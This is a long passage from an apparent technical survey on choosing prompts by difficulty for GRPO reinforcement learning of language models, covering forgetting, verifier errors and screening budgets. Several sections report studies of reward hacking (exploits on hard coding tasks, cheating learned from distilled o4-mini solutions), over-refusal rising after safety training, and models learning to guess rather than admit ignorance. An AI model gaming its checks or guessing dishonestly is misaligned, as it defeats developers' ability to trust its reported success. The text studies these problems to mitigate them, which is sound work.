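Permanent removal prevents this. If a developer screens the pool once with eight responses per prompt and drops every prompt whose responses all succeed or all fail, about 1,845 of the 2,000 refusal prompts disappear. If the success rate later falls to 80%, the remaining 155 prompts produce about 129 mixed groups per pass. Zhang and Stratos's rule, which permanently removes a prompt once more than 80% of its responses pass, carries the same risk.

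A narrow band applied at every step responds late to the decline. When the success rate on refusals has fallen to 95%, a third of the groups contain both passes and failures, but only 6% have the two to six passes that the band requires.

Permanent removal does save compute. Keeping the 1,845 solved refusal prompts requires generating 14,760 responses per pass, and nearly all of them provide no training signal while the policy continues to refuse correctly. If training makes only one pass through the pool, removing a prompt after it has been used has no effect because it would not be used again, but screening prompts before training still matters.

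### Silent groups under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, a silent group still has a gradient, because the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model on that prompt. Discarding the group removes this pull. In the example pool, refusals make up 20% of the prompts on which plain GRPO computes the penalty, but only 3% after silent groups are discarded. The penalty on maths prompts may still help preserve refusal behaviour somewhat, because the same parameters produce both kinds of response.

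*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes an experiment on silent prompts alone. The researchers sampled 512 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and collected 190 MATH problems on which all responses passed or all failed. When they ran GRPO on these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update. They conclude that such problems mainly limit how far the policy moves.

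The experiment confirms that silent prompts give no reward signal, but it provides little evidence about how strongly they keep the policy close to the reference model. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the KL gradient is zero. Without a reward signal to move the policy away, the KL penalty has almost nothing to correct. A better test would compare training on ordinary problems alone with training on both ordinary problems and silent prompts.

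The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, which is useful only where that model behaved well. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the penalty only to harmless prompts, because on harmful ones it would keep the policy close to the unsafe answers that training is meant to remove.

They also analyse the entropy bonus, a term that some trainers add to keep responses varied. In a silent group, only the KL penalty (with strength $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$) and the entropy bonus (with strength $\lambda_H$) affect the policy. The best policy is then

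$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_H}.$$

Since $\alpha$ is below 1, this policy is more varied than the reference model. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why unsafe answers become more diverse on prompts where every response is unsafe. The same effect applies to solved prompts. If the reference model refuses a request 99% of the time and has one other response, equal strengths would move the policy towards 91% refusals. A harmful answer in a sampled group would then earn a low reward and push the policy back towards refusing. With an entropy bonus, keeping solved prompts in the batch can therefore weaken good behaviour as well as protect it.

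### How often policies lose solved problems

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied how often a policy loses problems it has mastered, meaning that all its responses in a group passed. If $M_t$ is the set of mastered problems at step $t$, they define retention as

$$\frac{|M_t\cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}.$$

If a policy has mastered 400 problems at one step and still masters 340 of them 100 steps later, retention is 85%. The total can stay the same while the policy loses problems, because it also masters new ones. Qin and colleagues call this change in the set of mastered problems correct-set turnover.

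Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open model that accepts images and text, was trained without a KL penalty. In 1,275 later checks of mastered problems, each with eight attempts, 269 (21%) produced both right and wrong answers. This does not prove that the model forgot anything, because a model with a constant 97% success rate on a problem would give mixed results in 22% of such checks and could easily get all eight attempts right on the first visit.

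Qin and colleagues ran a more convincing, controlled comparison. Starting from one checkpoint, they reintroduced the same mastered problems either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. They counted a problem as retained only if all 16 new responses passed. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of immediate review.

The policy mostly got worse at problems it had rarely solved before training. Qin and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each of 700 validation problems before and after training with GRPO. Of the 137 problems that started with a success rate above zero but no higher than 10%, 24% got worse. On the 87 problems that started above 90%, the average success rate fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%. Problems that a policy solves almost every time therefore seem fairly safe from such losses, at least when they resemble the training problems.

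#### Reviewing solved problems

Qin and colleagues' method, ReMind, returns a few mastered problems to training:

1. When all eight responses to a new problem pass, add the problem to a review queue with a probability of 25%.
2. Every fifth step, replace 10% of the batch with problems from the front of the queue.
3. Sample new responses to these problems and train on them as usual.
4. Remove a problem from the queue if all its responses pass again, and otherwise put it at the back.

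Reviews make up about 2% of the training prompts and take about 3% of the total time. The table compares ReMind with simpler ways to use the same 2%, by average score on eight image and text benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 57.9% |
| Plain GRPO | 60.3% |
| GRPO with random mastered problems | 62.4% |
| GRPO with random problems seen before | 62.9% |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.1% |

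ReMind gained 3.8 points over plain GRPO, but repeating random problems gained 2.7. Random reviews drawn only from mastered problems did slightly worse than those drawn from all earlier problems. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on reviewing solved problems specifically. ReMind's 1.1-point lead over random repetition may come from returning to problems that the policy had started to get wrong.

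Three more ReMind runs averaged 64.2% with almost no variation, but Qin and colleagues report no repeated runs of plain GRPO. Two of the eight benchmarks also account for more than half of the total gain.

ReMind improved DAPO by a similar amount, from 61.0% to 64.5%, so a trainer can discard groups whose answers all receive the same reward and still benefit from reviews. Raising the share of reviews from 2% to 10% lowered GRPO's average to 62.8%.

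Qin and colleagues also tested MCPO, which uses a KL term to limit drift on mastered problems. It scored 61.3%, about one point above plain GRPO. MCPO also changes the weight of problems that the policy mostly solves, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL term.

### A direct test of permanent removal

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs in real software projects, using 7,500 tasks. They removed a task for the rest of the run once all eight attempts at it passed. By step 350, this had removed 44% of the tasks for the 4B model and 41% for the 9B model.

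The researchers then took 300 removed tasks from each of three datasets and tested each model on its own set, with four attempts per task. They repeated the test on the same tasks at step 500. The table shows average rewards, where a solved task scores 1, a failed task scores 0 and an invalid response scores −1.

| Dataset | 4B, step 350 | 4B, step 500 | 9B, step 350 | 9B, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
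| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The removed tasks still scored about 0.95 at step 350, so most of them had been close to mastered when the rule removed them. A lucky group could also lead to removal, since a task with a success rate of 80% passes eight times in a row 17% of the time, but luck doesn't explain most of the removals. The 4B model's later losses are therefore real forgetting, and they are large compared with the 9B model's.

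Part of the decline came from badly formatted output. On R2E-Gym, invalid responses rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Each one lowers the total by 1 if the attempt would otherwise have failed and by 2 if it would have passed, so the increase accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of the decline.

The training reward did not show the problem. To make steps comparable, Liu and colleagues gave every removed task a reward of 1. At step 450, this adjusted reward was 0.614, but the average on the tasks still in training was 0.258. The adjusted reward would have been the same if the model had forgotten every removed task.

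Liu and colleagues did not repeat the 4B run with the solved tasks left in, so the experiment doesn't show that removing them caused the forgetting. The model may have been getting worse overall, since its score on separate test problems also fell and its formatting deteriorated. Keeping the tasks would at least have given the trainer mixed groups to learn from once the model began to fail them. The 9B model kept its skills with almost as many tasks removed, so the harm may depend on the model's size or the run's stability.

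As a compromise, *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) suggests moving solved problems to a separate pool and occasionally testing a small random batch of them, starting with those that have waited longest. In the three-topic example, testing 100 of the removed refusal prompts takes 800 responses, or 1% of a full pass. About eight groups would be mixed if the success rate were still 99%, and about 83 if it had fallen to 80%.

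### Long training on hard problems

Choosing only hard problems drops the easy ones without checking whether the policy can still solve them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained the model on MATH, discarded the problems it still never solved, and split the rest into easy and hard sets by success rate, estimated from 64 responses per problem. They then trained separate policies on the two sets, without a KL penalty.

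Primacy bias here means that a model relies too heavily on what it learned early, during pretraining. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this bias makes reinforcement learning improve easy problems quickly and hard ones slowly. Learning the hard ones requires long training, which moves the model further from its starting point and damages abilities it already had.

They first tested the idea with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it mostly on a few common digits and then used GRPO to train it mostly on the rare ones. The network's errors on the common digits increased steadily.

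When Nguyen and colleagues extended a language model's training on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps, its single-try accuracy on MATH500 tended to fall. They attribute this to the model forgetting easy problems. Meanwhile, the trained model solved a growing number of problems that the original model had never solved, succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

After 512 steps, however, training on hard problems had preserved more of the model's ability to solve problems than training on all problems. The table shows the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts.

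| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All problems | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard problems | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy problems | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

A policy can lose single-try accuracy and still do well on this measure, which requires only one success in 128 attempts. Forgetting also depends on the length of training, so the results don't support a simple rule that including easy problems prevents it. Nguyen and colleagues ran each setting only once and did not test a mixture of hard problems with a few easy ones, which would show how much review is enough.

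### Refusals and other safety behaviour

The 99% success rate in the example pool is realistic for some models and requests but not for others. Before Chen and colleagues' safety training, Qwen3-8B gave harmful responses to 4% of the requests in the safety benchmark StrongREJECT and 35% of those in HarmBench, also a safety benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave harmful responses to more than half of the requests in each benchmark, so a filter that drops solved prompts would keep many of them.

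Harmless requests that sound dangerous are closer to the example. The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrongly refused 0.4% of such requests in the XSTest benchmark before ordinary GRPO for safety and 25.6% afterwards. The increase was much smaller for the other three models, none of which refused more than 6.4% after training.

If every request of this kind had a success rate of 99.6%, screening with eight responses each would drop 97% of them as solved. Once the success rate fell to 74.4%, 91% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures, and could teach the model to stop refusing. A developer who had dropped the solved requests would lose most of that signal.

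Behaviour can also get worse on the kind of request that training targets, so keeping safety prompts in the pool does not guarantee that the model will stay safe. After ordinary GRPO with safety rewards, Qwen3-4B's harmful responses rose from 8% to 32% on StrongREJECT, although they fell on HarmBench.

Studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning have found conflicting evidence about its side effects. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports more stereotyping and too many refusals of harmless requests after training with GRPO and similar methods. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety. There, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with SimpleRL-Zoo, a reinforcement learning recipe for maths, scored lower for harmfulness than the original on four of five measures from one classifier. But the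 original model often gave harmful responses, so it had little safe behaviour to lose.

None of these studies compared a run that kept solved safety prompts with one that dropped them. The risk that dropping them weakens refusals is therefore an inference from how GRPO works and from forgetting on maths and coding tasks, and nobody has yet measured its size.

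## What a model learns from prompts it almost never solves

If a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts, all eight responses fail in about 92% of its groups of eight, and those groups provide no learning signal. In most of the others, exactly one response passes, and GRPO reinforces it strongly. This helps if the response contains an idea that the policy was missing, but does harm if it was a lucky guess, a wrong answer that the verifier accepted, or an exploit that passed the check without doing the task.

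### The weight of one success

If $k$ of $G$ responses pass, GRPO's formula gives each pass and each fail these advantages:

$$A_{\text{pass}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{fail}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

When one response in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ and each failure an advantage of −0.38. If four responses pass, each pass gets only 1. A lone success therefore counts 2.65 times as much as a success on a prompt that the policy solves half the time. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reduces this ratio to 1.75.

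In a group of 64 responses, a single correct response gets an advantage of 7.94. If the trainer averages over all responses in the group, that response contributes 7.94/64 = 0.12 to the update, compared with 2.65/8 = 0.33 in a group of eight. Larger groups therefore reduce the influence of a single lucky response, although they are also more likely to contain one.

### How many rewarded responses are wrong

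Suppose a verifier accepts every correct response and also a share $f$ of the wrong ones. If the true success rate is $p$, the share of rewarded responses that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

The table shows what happens in 10,000 responses when the verifier accepts 2% of wrong responses.

| True success rate | Correct and rewarded | Wrong but rewarded | Share of rewards that are wrong |
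|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 15% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 28% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 66% |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 100% |

The verifier has the same error rates in every row, but on the hardest prompts most of its rewards go to wrong responses. Even an impossible prompt can produce a training signal, since a group of eight responses has a 15% chance of containing at least one wrong response that passes.

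A verifier's precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, can therefore be high on easier prompts but much lower on harder ones. If it is 99% when the policy succeeds half the time, it falls to 50% when the policy succeeds 1% of the time.

For simple maths answers, 2% is a pessimistic assumption. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On MATH500, one such checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Code tests are often weaker. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two coding benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

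Zhang also tested how much harm such errors do. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a stronger set of about 105 per task. Nearly half of the responses that passed the original tests but failed the stronger ones were actually incorrect. After 400 steps, with five seeds per version, training on the original tests lowered accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 points compared with training on the stronger set, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The share of false rewards did not grow during training.

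False rewards did far more damage in an experiment from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). Over a short run of GRPO, the share of test responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same pattern appeared in all five seeds. Before GRPO began, 56% of the accepted responses were wrong, which is close to the 66% in the table for a success rate of 1%.

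Both experiments concern verifier errors in general, and neither compared hard prompts with easy ones. Together, they suggest that occasional false rewards may do little harm on an ordinary pool but can dominate training when they outnumber correct rewards. False rewards are more likely to outnumber correct ones in a pool of very hard prompts.

### Wrong keys and lucky guesses

Prompts with a low success rate are also more likely to be faulty. If the answer key is wrong, a policy that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong every time. Suppose 200 of 10,000 problems have wrong keys, and the policy rarely solves 500 of the others. Only 2% of the pool is faulty, but if a selector keeps the problems with low success rates, 29% of its selection will be faulty. On those faulty problems, only responses that match the wrong key earn a reward.

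*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a small check of this kind on statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions. The researchers reviewed every question that at most one of the tested language models had answered correctly, and found two with wrong answer keys. The others were hard, depended on images, or referred to other questions and couldn't be answered alone. So most of these questions weren't mislabelled, but some were still useless for training.

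Image labels show a similar pattern. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), 62% of the wrong labels were on images that people also found hard, compared with 10% of the right labels. Part of this difference comes from the definition of a hard image, which is one that many people mislabelled.

How often a policy guesses correctly depends on the answer format. A policy that guesses at random still gets 25% of four-option questions right, which is enough to pass a filter that keeps prompts with success rates between 20% and 80%. On yes/no questions it gets 50%, the success rate many selectors target. If the policy can solve a four-option question 5% of the time and otherwise guesses, 83% of its rewarded answers are guesses. A lower limit on success rate therefore doesn't remove guessable questions, and the developer has to change the format, for instance by asking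 for the answer without giving options.

### Right answers by the wrong method

Even a correct answer to an open question can come from a method the developer didn't want to reinforce. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies solutions that reach the right answer by guessing, searching or checking candidates instead of deriving it. In one case, a model had to find six consecutive primes from their 32-digit product. It estimated their size, then tested nearby numbers until the product matched.

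The rate of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on common maths problems to 28.3% on Olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. Across recent leading models, shortcuts produced 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers counted as correct.

These rates come from a language-model judge, which the researchers compared with experts' labels on 300 solutions in maths, physics and chemistry. The judge detected only 61% of the shortcuts the experts marked, but it also flagged solutions they had accepted, so its overall rate of 32% was close to their 35%. It is much better at estimating how common shortcuts are than at identifying which solutions used one.

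Ren and colleagues studied finished models, so their results don't show what training on these solutions would do. A developer may also be happy with a policy that finds primes by searching. The risk is greater with unsupported guesses, because GRPO reinforces every token of a solution that passes. Chen and colleagues' "unlearnable" maths problems may be an example, since the rare correct answers to those problems often came from bad reasoning.

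### Exploits on hard tasks

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through an exploit. When a task is impossible, an exploit may be the only way to earn any reward. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests to teach it reward hacking.

Hard but solvable tasks have a weaker version of the same problem. Suppose one of eight responses uses an exploit. If the other seven try to do the task and fail, the exploit gets an advantage of 2.65. If four of them succeed, its advantage is only 0.77, and GRPO also reinforces the four legitimate solutions.

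Finished models also use exploits more often on harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests five models on three puzzle games, each at five levels of difficulty. The rate of exploits rose with difficulty for most models and games. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares standard tasks with harder versions that contain the same exploits but require more honest work. None of the 13 models used exploits less often on the harder versions, and the overall increase was statistically significant, although some models' rates rose only from zero to between 1% and 2%.

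*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for a cause inside a Qwen model and finds that a pattern of internal activity associated with a task going badly became stronger leading up to an exploit. This evidence is preliminary because one test included only five runs with exploits.

Those results describe how models behave on hard tasks. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports what a model learned from training on them. Without a monitor, Qwen3-4B learned an exploit in every training run on a hard set of coding problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set, where the exploit appeared about 70 steps later on average. This is direct evidence that the choice of prompts can affect reward hacking.

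The order of the prompts also affects when reward hacking begins. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 GRPO runs on coding problems with known flaws in their checks. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses used an exploit. Onset came earlier when easy problems came first than under many other orders. They suggest that this order leaves the hard problems together at the end, where few correct responses compete with the exploit. This explanation fits Wong and colleagues' result, since an easier pool provides more correct responses throughout training.

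Deng and colleagues also built a simulator to predict when reward hacking would begin and used it to choose four other orders for the same problems. In real training runs, reward hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. A developer may therefore be able to delay reward hacking without dropping any prompts.

Sampling more responses to each prompt could cause the policy to start learning an exploit earlier. If the policy uses an exploit once in 1,000 responses, a group of 16 responses has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Reinforce-Ada samples extra responses for hard prompts, which makes it more likely to find rare exploits as well as rare correct solutions.

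Exploits can also enter through training examples from a stronger model. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote solutions to arithmetic puzzles and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct one. The researchers kept every solution that passed the tests, including exploits, which made up 1.2% of the 15,599 examples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, but when it was first trained to imitate these examples, it cheated on 96% of the puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning.

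Only two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested learned to cheat without such examples, so flawed checks don't always lead to reward hacking. But the experiment shows why a verifier alone isn't enough to choose examples for hard prompts. If the stronger model solves only a few of these prompts honestly, exploits may make up a large share of the solutions that pass the verifier.

### Prompts with no answer

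Some questions can't be answered because they leave out necessary information, and the right response is to say so. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes models less likely to do this. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 maths problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave this reply 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models.

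The reward can teach a policy to guess rather than admit ignorance, because on a solvable problem "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess is sometimes right. If seven of eight responses admit ignorance and one guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of 2.65 and each admission gets −0.38. Training on prompts that the policy almost never solves may therefore be especially likely to teach it to guess. This is an inference, because Shi and colleagues' result concerns reinforcement learning in general, and they didn't compare hard prompts with easy ones.

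They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the reply "I don't know" on those. The table compares the models trained with and without the unanswerable problems. The AMC set has only 40 problems.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable problems: without, with | MATH500 accuracy: without, with | AMC accuracy: without, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 70%, 70% | 55%, 47% |
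| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 72%, 72% | 57%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 43%, 40% | 15%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 70%, 70% | 57%, 47% |

The three larger models learned to answer that they didn't know, and this carried over to factual questions outside maths. The smallest model needed a pool with 30% unanswerable problems to learn this. Higher shares also reduced accuracy on solvable problems. With 50% unanswerable problems, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable ones fell from about 55% to 45%.

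Accuracy counts "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how much of this loss came from the models giving up on problems they could have solved. Some of the training data may have encouraged this by rewarding them for giving up on problems that had answers. Another language model created the unanswerable problems by altering solvable ones, for instance by deleting a condition, and a manual check found that only 87% of its changes made the problem unanswerable.

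A difficulty filter can remove the unanswerable prompts that developers add to teach a model to say "I don't know." If the model gives that reply to only 1% of them, a filter that keeps prompts with success rates between 20% and 80% removes nearly all of them as too hard. If training raises the rate to 85%, the same filter removes most of them as too easy. Developers should therefore exempt these prompts from the filter.

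Developers can also create unanswerable prompts by accident. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to make open-ended requests more specific for QUBRIC. Without guidance, the model often wrote requests that referred to guidelines or documents that don't exist. Every response then failed, or the rubric tested whether the policy refused to answer. They avoided this by building each new request around facts from strong models' answers to the original request.

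### The case for keeping hard prompts

A filter that keeps only prompts with success rates above 20% removes problems that require an idea the policy almost never has, along with the responses that could teach it that idea. Raising a success rate from 50% to 90% mostly makes an existing ability more reliable, whereas raising it from 1% to 50% adds an ability the policy barely had.

Some hard problems are also easier than a few failed attempts suggest, and others become solvable later in training. In Nguyen and colleagues' long runs on hard problems, the policy learned to solve some that the original model never solved, though it became somewhat worse at easier ones.

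The case against training on prompts the model almost never solves is strongest when compute is limited. At a success rate of 1%, a model needs about 100 responses to produce both a pass and a fail. In Singh and colleagues' tests, aiming for a success rate of 25% instead of 50% removed the gain from selection. Hard prompts are therefore more useful in a long run with a reliable verifier than in a short run with a weak one. This applies to reinforcement learning, since difficult preference data raises separate problems.

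### Hints, partial solutions and corrected failures

A developer can make a hard prompt easier instead of dropping it. Suppose a problem has two difficult steps, and the policy gets each right 10% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 1% of the time. A hint that supplies one step raises the success rate to 10%. The chance that a group of eight responses includes both right and wrong ones then rises from 8% to 57%. If the verifier accepts 2% of wrong responses, the share of rewards that go to wrong responses falls from 66% to 15%.

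Fang and colleagues use hints of this kind in a method called PieceHint:

1. A stronger language model divides a correct solution into steps and scores each for how hard and important it is.
2. The trainer adds the highest-scoring steps to the prompt, with more hints for problems that the policy solves less often.
3. After the policy has practised a problem a set number of times, the trainer removes the least important remaining hint.
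4. This continues until the policy has to solve the problem alone.

Training with PieceHint raised the average score of Nemotron-1.5B, a small reasoning model, from 55.5% to 62.6% on six maths benchmarks, where it was tested without hints. This gain is measured against the model before training, so it includes any improvement that reinforcement learning would have produced without hints. The result also doesn't show that hints help a model learn from problems it never solves, because Fang and colleagues removed problems that the policy never solved during screening.

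Another method, StepHint, gives the policy the beginning of a correct solution, such as the first half of its steps, and lets it finish the rest. According to Fang and colleagues, this makes training converge faster and helps preserve the chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts. But they object that the opening steps may be routine, with the difficult idea coming later. Too many hints can also make the policy's solutions less varied.

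Hints and partial solutions require a correct solution. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, use the policy's own wrong answers instead. Their method, CIPO, shows the policy the problem with one of its failed attempts and samples new solutions. A small slip at the end is easier to correct than a hopeless approach, so the success rate of these corrections provides information that a failing grade alone doesn't. CIPO also shows the policy some of its successful attempts and penalises it for turning a right answer into a wrong one.

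With Qwen3-4B, CIPO averaged 64.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 59.8% for GRPO with eight responses per prompt. CIPO samples eight corrections as well as eight ordinary responses, so GRPO with 16 responses, which averaged 61.1%, is a fairer comparison. Given 32 attempts at each competition problem, CIPO solved 85.6% of them at least once, compared with 78.3% for GRPO with eight responses and 71.9% with 16. However, CIPO prioritizes problems with moderate success rates when it chooses which attempts to correct, so these results don't measure how well correction works on problems that the policy almost never solves.

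## Planning and checking a selection run

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, made up of 5,000 maths problems, 3,000 coding problems and 2,000 requests that the model should refuse. The developer plans to train a policy with GRPO for 500 steps. Each step uses 64 prompts with eight responses each, so training generates 256,000 responses. The developer wants to train mainly on prompts with a success rate between 20% and 80%.

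### The screening budget

Screening every prompt with eight responses takes 80,000 responses, or 31% of the number used in training. Chakma and colleagues projected that repeated measurements of their own prompt pool would reach a similarity of 0.90 with 242 responses per prompt. Using that many here would take 2.42 million responses, more than nine times the number used in training.

Most of those responses would go to prompts whose label is hardly in doubt. A two-stage plan starts with eight responses each and measures again only the prompts near a cut-off. Suppose the results are as follows:

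| Passes out of 8 | Prompts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,500 | Remove |
| 1 or 2 | 1,500 | Measure again |
| 3 to 5 | 2,000 | Keep |
| 6 or 7 | 1,500 | Measure again |
| 8 | 2,500 | Remove |

Sampling 56 more responses for each of the 3,000 uncertain prompts adds 168,000 responses, for a total of 248,000. That is about a tenth of the number needed to sample 242 responses for every prompt. Bringing only the uncertain prompts up to 242 responses each would raise the total to 782,000.

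If a prompt has a true success rate of 25%, the two-stage plan raises the chance of keeping it from 63% to about 80%. About half of the remaining mistakes happen because the prompt gets no pass in its first eight attempts and never reaches the second stage.

The developer should base the final decision on all 64 responses combined, rather than require separate measurements to agree. When Chakma and colleagues kept the "hard" label only for problems that received it in all five training runs, they recovered only 54% of the problems labelled hard in a single measurement of 128 responses.

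*An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem* (2016) studies how to divide a fixed number of noisy measurements among many options to find those above a cut-off. A near-optimal division gives each option a number of measurements inversely proportional to its squared distance from the cut-off. If eight responses are enough for a prompt 30 percentage points from the cut-off, a prompt 10 points away needs 72 and one 5 points away needs 288.

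Even the smallest screening may take more responses than it saves in one run. The filter that Singh and colleagues tested, which needed no screening, saved 22% of the tokens on the two models where it helped. The same saving here would be about 56,000 responses, fewer than the 80,000 that the single screening takes. A developer would have to use the screening results in two runs to save responses overall, or in five runs with the two-stage plan. The two-stage plan therefore makes sense mainly when several runs from the same starting policy will use the same pool.

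### Safeguards and their costs

Suppose half of the remeasured prompts fall inside the band, leaving 3,500 to train on. The developer builds each batch of 64 from 56 of these prompts and eight drawn uniformly from the whole pool.

The uniform share requires no extra responses, but it reduces the training signal. If 90% of groups from selected prompts are mixed, compared with 45% of groups from uniformly drawn prompts, the expected number of mixed groups per step falls from 57.6 to 54, a loss of about 6%. But the uniform share gives every prompt some chance of selection, including those that the screening removed by mistake.

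Each selected prompt comes up eight times on average over the run, compared with 3.2 times if all 10,000 prompts were in use. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) describes a method that deliberately reuses prompts of medium difficulty, with new responses each time. To reduce the risk of overfitting, the method sets a waiting period before a prompt can return and limits how many times it can be used.

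Domain quotas stop the difficulty filter from changing the mix of domains. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes keeping a fixed ratio of domains in every batch and choosing prompts by difficulty only within each domain. Training moves from easier to harder prompts, and when progress stalls, NVIDIA measures the tasks' difficulty again with the best checkpoint so far.

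In the example, a quota that matches the pool gives 28 of the 56 selected places to maths, 17 to coding and 11 to refusals. If only 100 refusal prompts are in the band, each comes up about 55 times during the run. The developer can widen the band for this topic, but if the model refuses most of the added requests 99% of the time, 11 of them produce fewer than one mixed group per step on average.

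Removed prompts need re-testing because their success rates change. *MiMo* (2025), a report on Xiaomi's reasoning model, found in preliminary studies that removing solved problems entirely made policy updates unstable. The developers instead kept these problems in a separate pool and sampled from it with a probability of 10%. At that rate, the run in the example would generate about 25,600 of its responses from solved prompts, and most of their groups would be silent.

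Testing the removed prompts only occasionally takes fewer responses. The developer can choose 250 of them, sample eight responses to each before training, and repeat this after 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps. The five tests take 10,000 responses, or 4% of the training run. If 50 of the 250 prompts are requests that the model should refuse, a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 90% raises the expected number of failures per test from 4 to 40. Prompts whose success rates have moved into the band can return to training.

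The test before training matters because a prompt that passed every attempt during screening may still have a true success rate below 100%. *MCPO* (Liao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with 16 responses per prompt. Prompts on which all 16 responses passed had an average success rate of about 95% one step later, and the paper attributes this drop to policy drift. But some drop would appear even if the policy hadn't changed. If every success rate were equally likely in the pool, prompts with 16 passes out of 16 would average 94% on new attempts. Real pools contain more prompts that are almost always solved than this assumes, so drift may explain part of the drop, but measuring its effect requires a second sample from the unchanged policy.

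The 2,500 prompts with no passes need a manual check for wrong answer keys, missing information and broken tests. At three minutes each, checking all of them would take 125 hours, while a random sample of 200 would take 10. If 30 of the 200 are faulty, the share of faulty prompts among all 2,500 is probably between 10% and 20%, or 250 to 500 prompts. The reviewer can then look for more faults among prompts where most responses agree on an answer that differs from the key. Prompts without faults should stay available for retesting, because the policy may still solve some of them.

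The plan generates 514,000 responses with two-stage screening and the re-tests, about twice as many as the training alone. With the single screening, it generates 346,000.

### Correcting the average with importance weights

Selection changes the average over prompts. An importance weight corrects this by multiplying each drawn prompt's contribution by

$$w(x)=\frac{t(x)}{q(x)},$$

where $t(x)$ is the probability that the developer wants prompt $x$ to have and $q(x)$ is the probability that the selector draws it.

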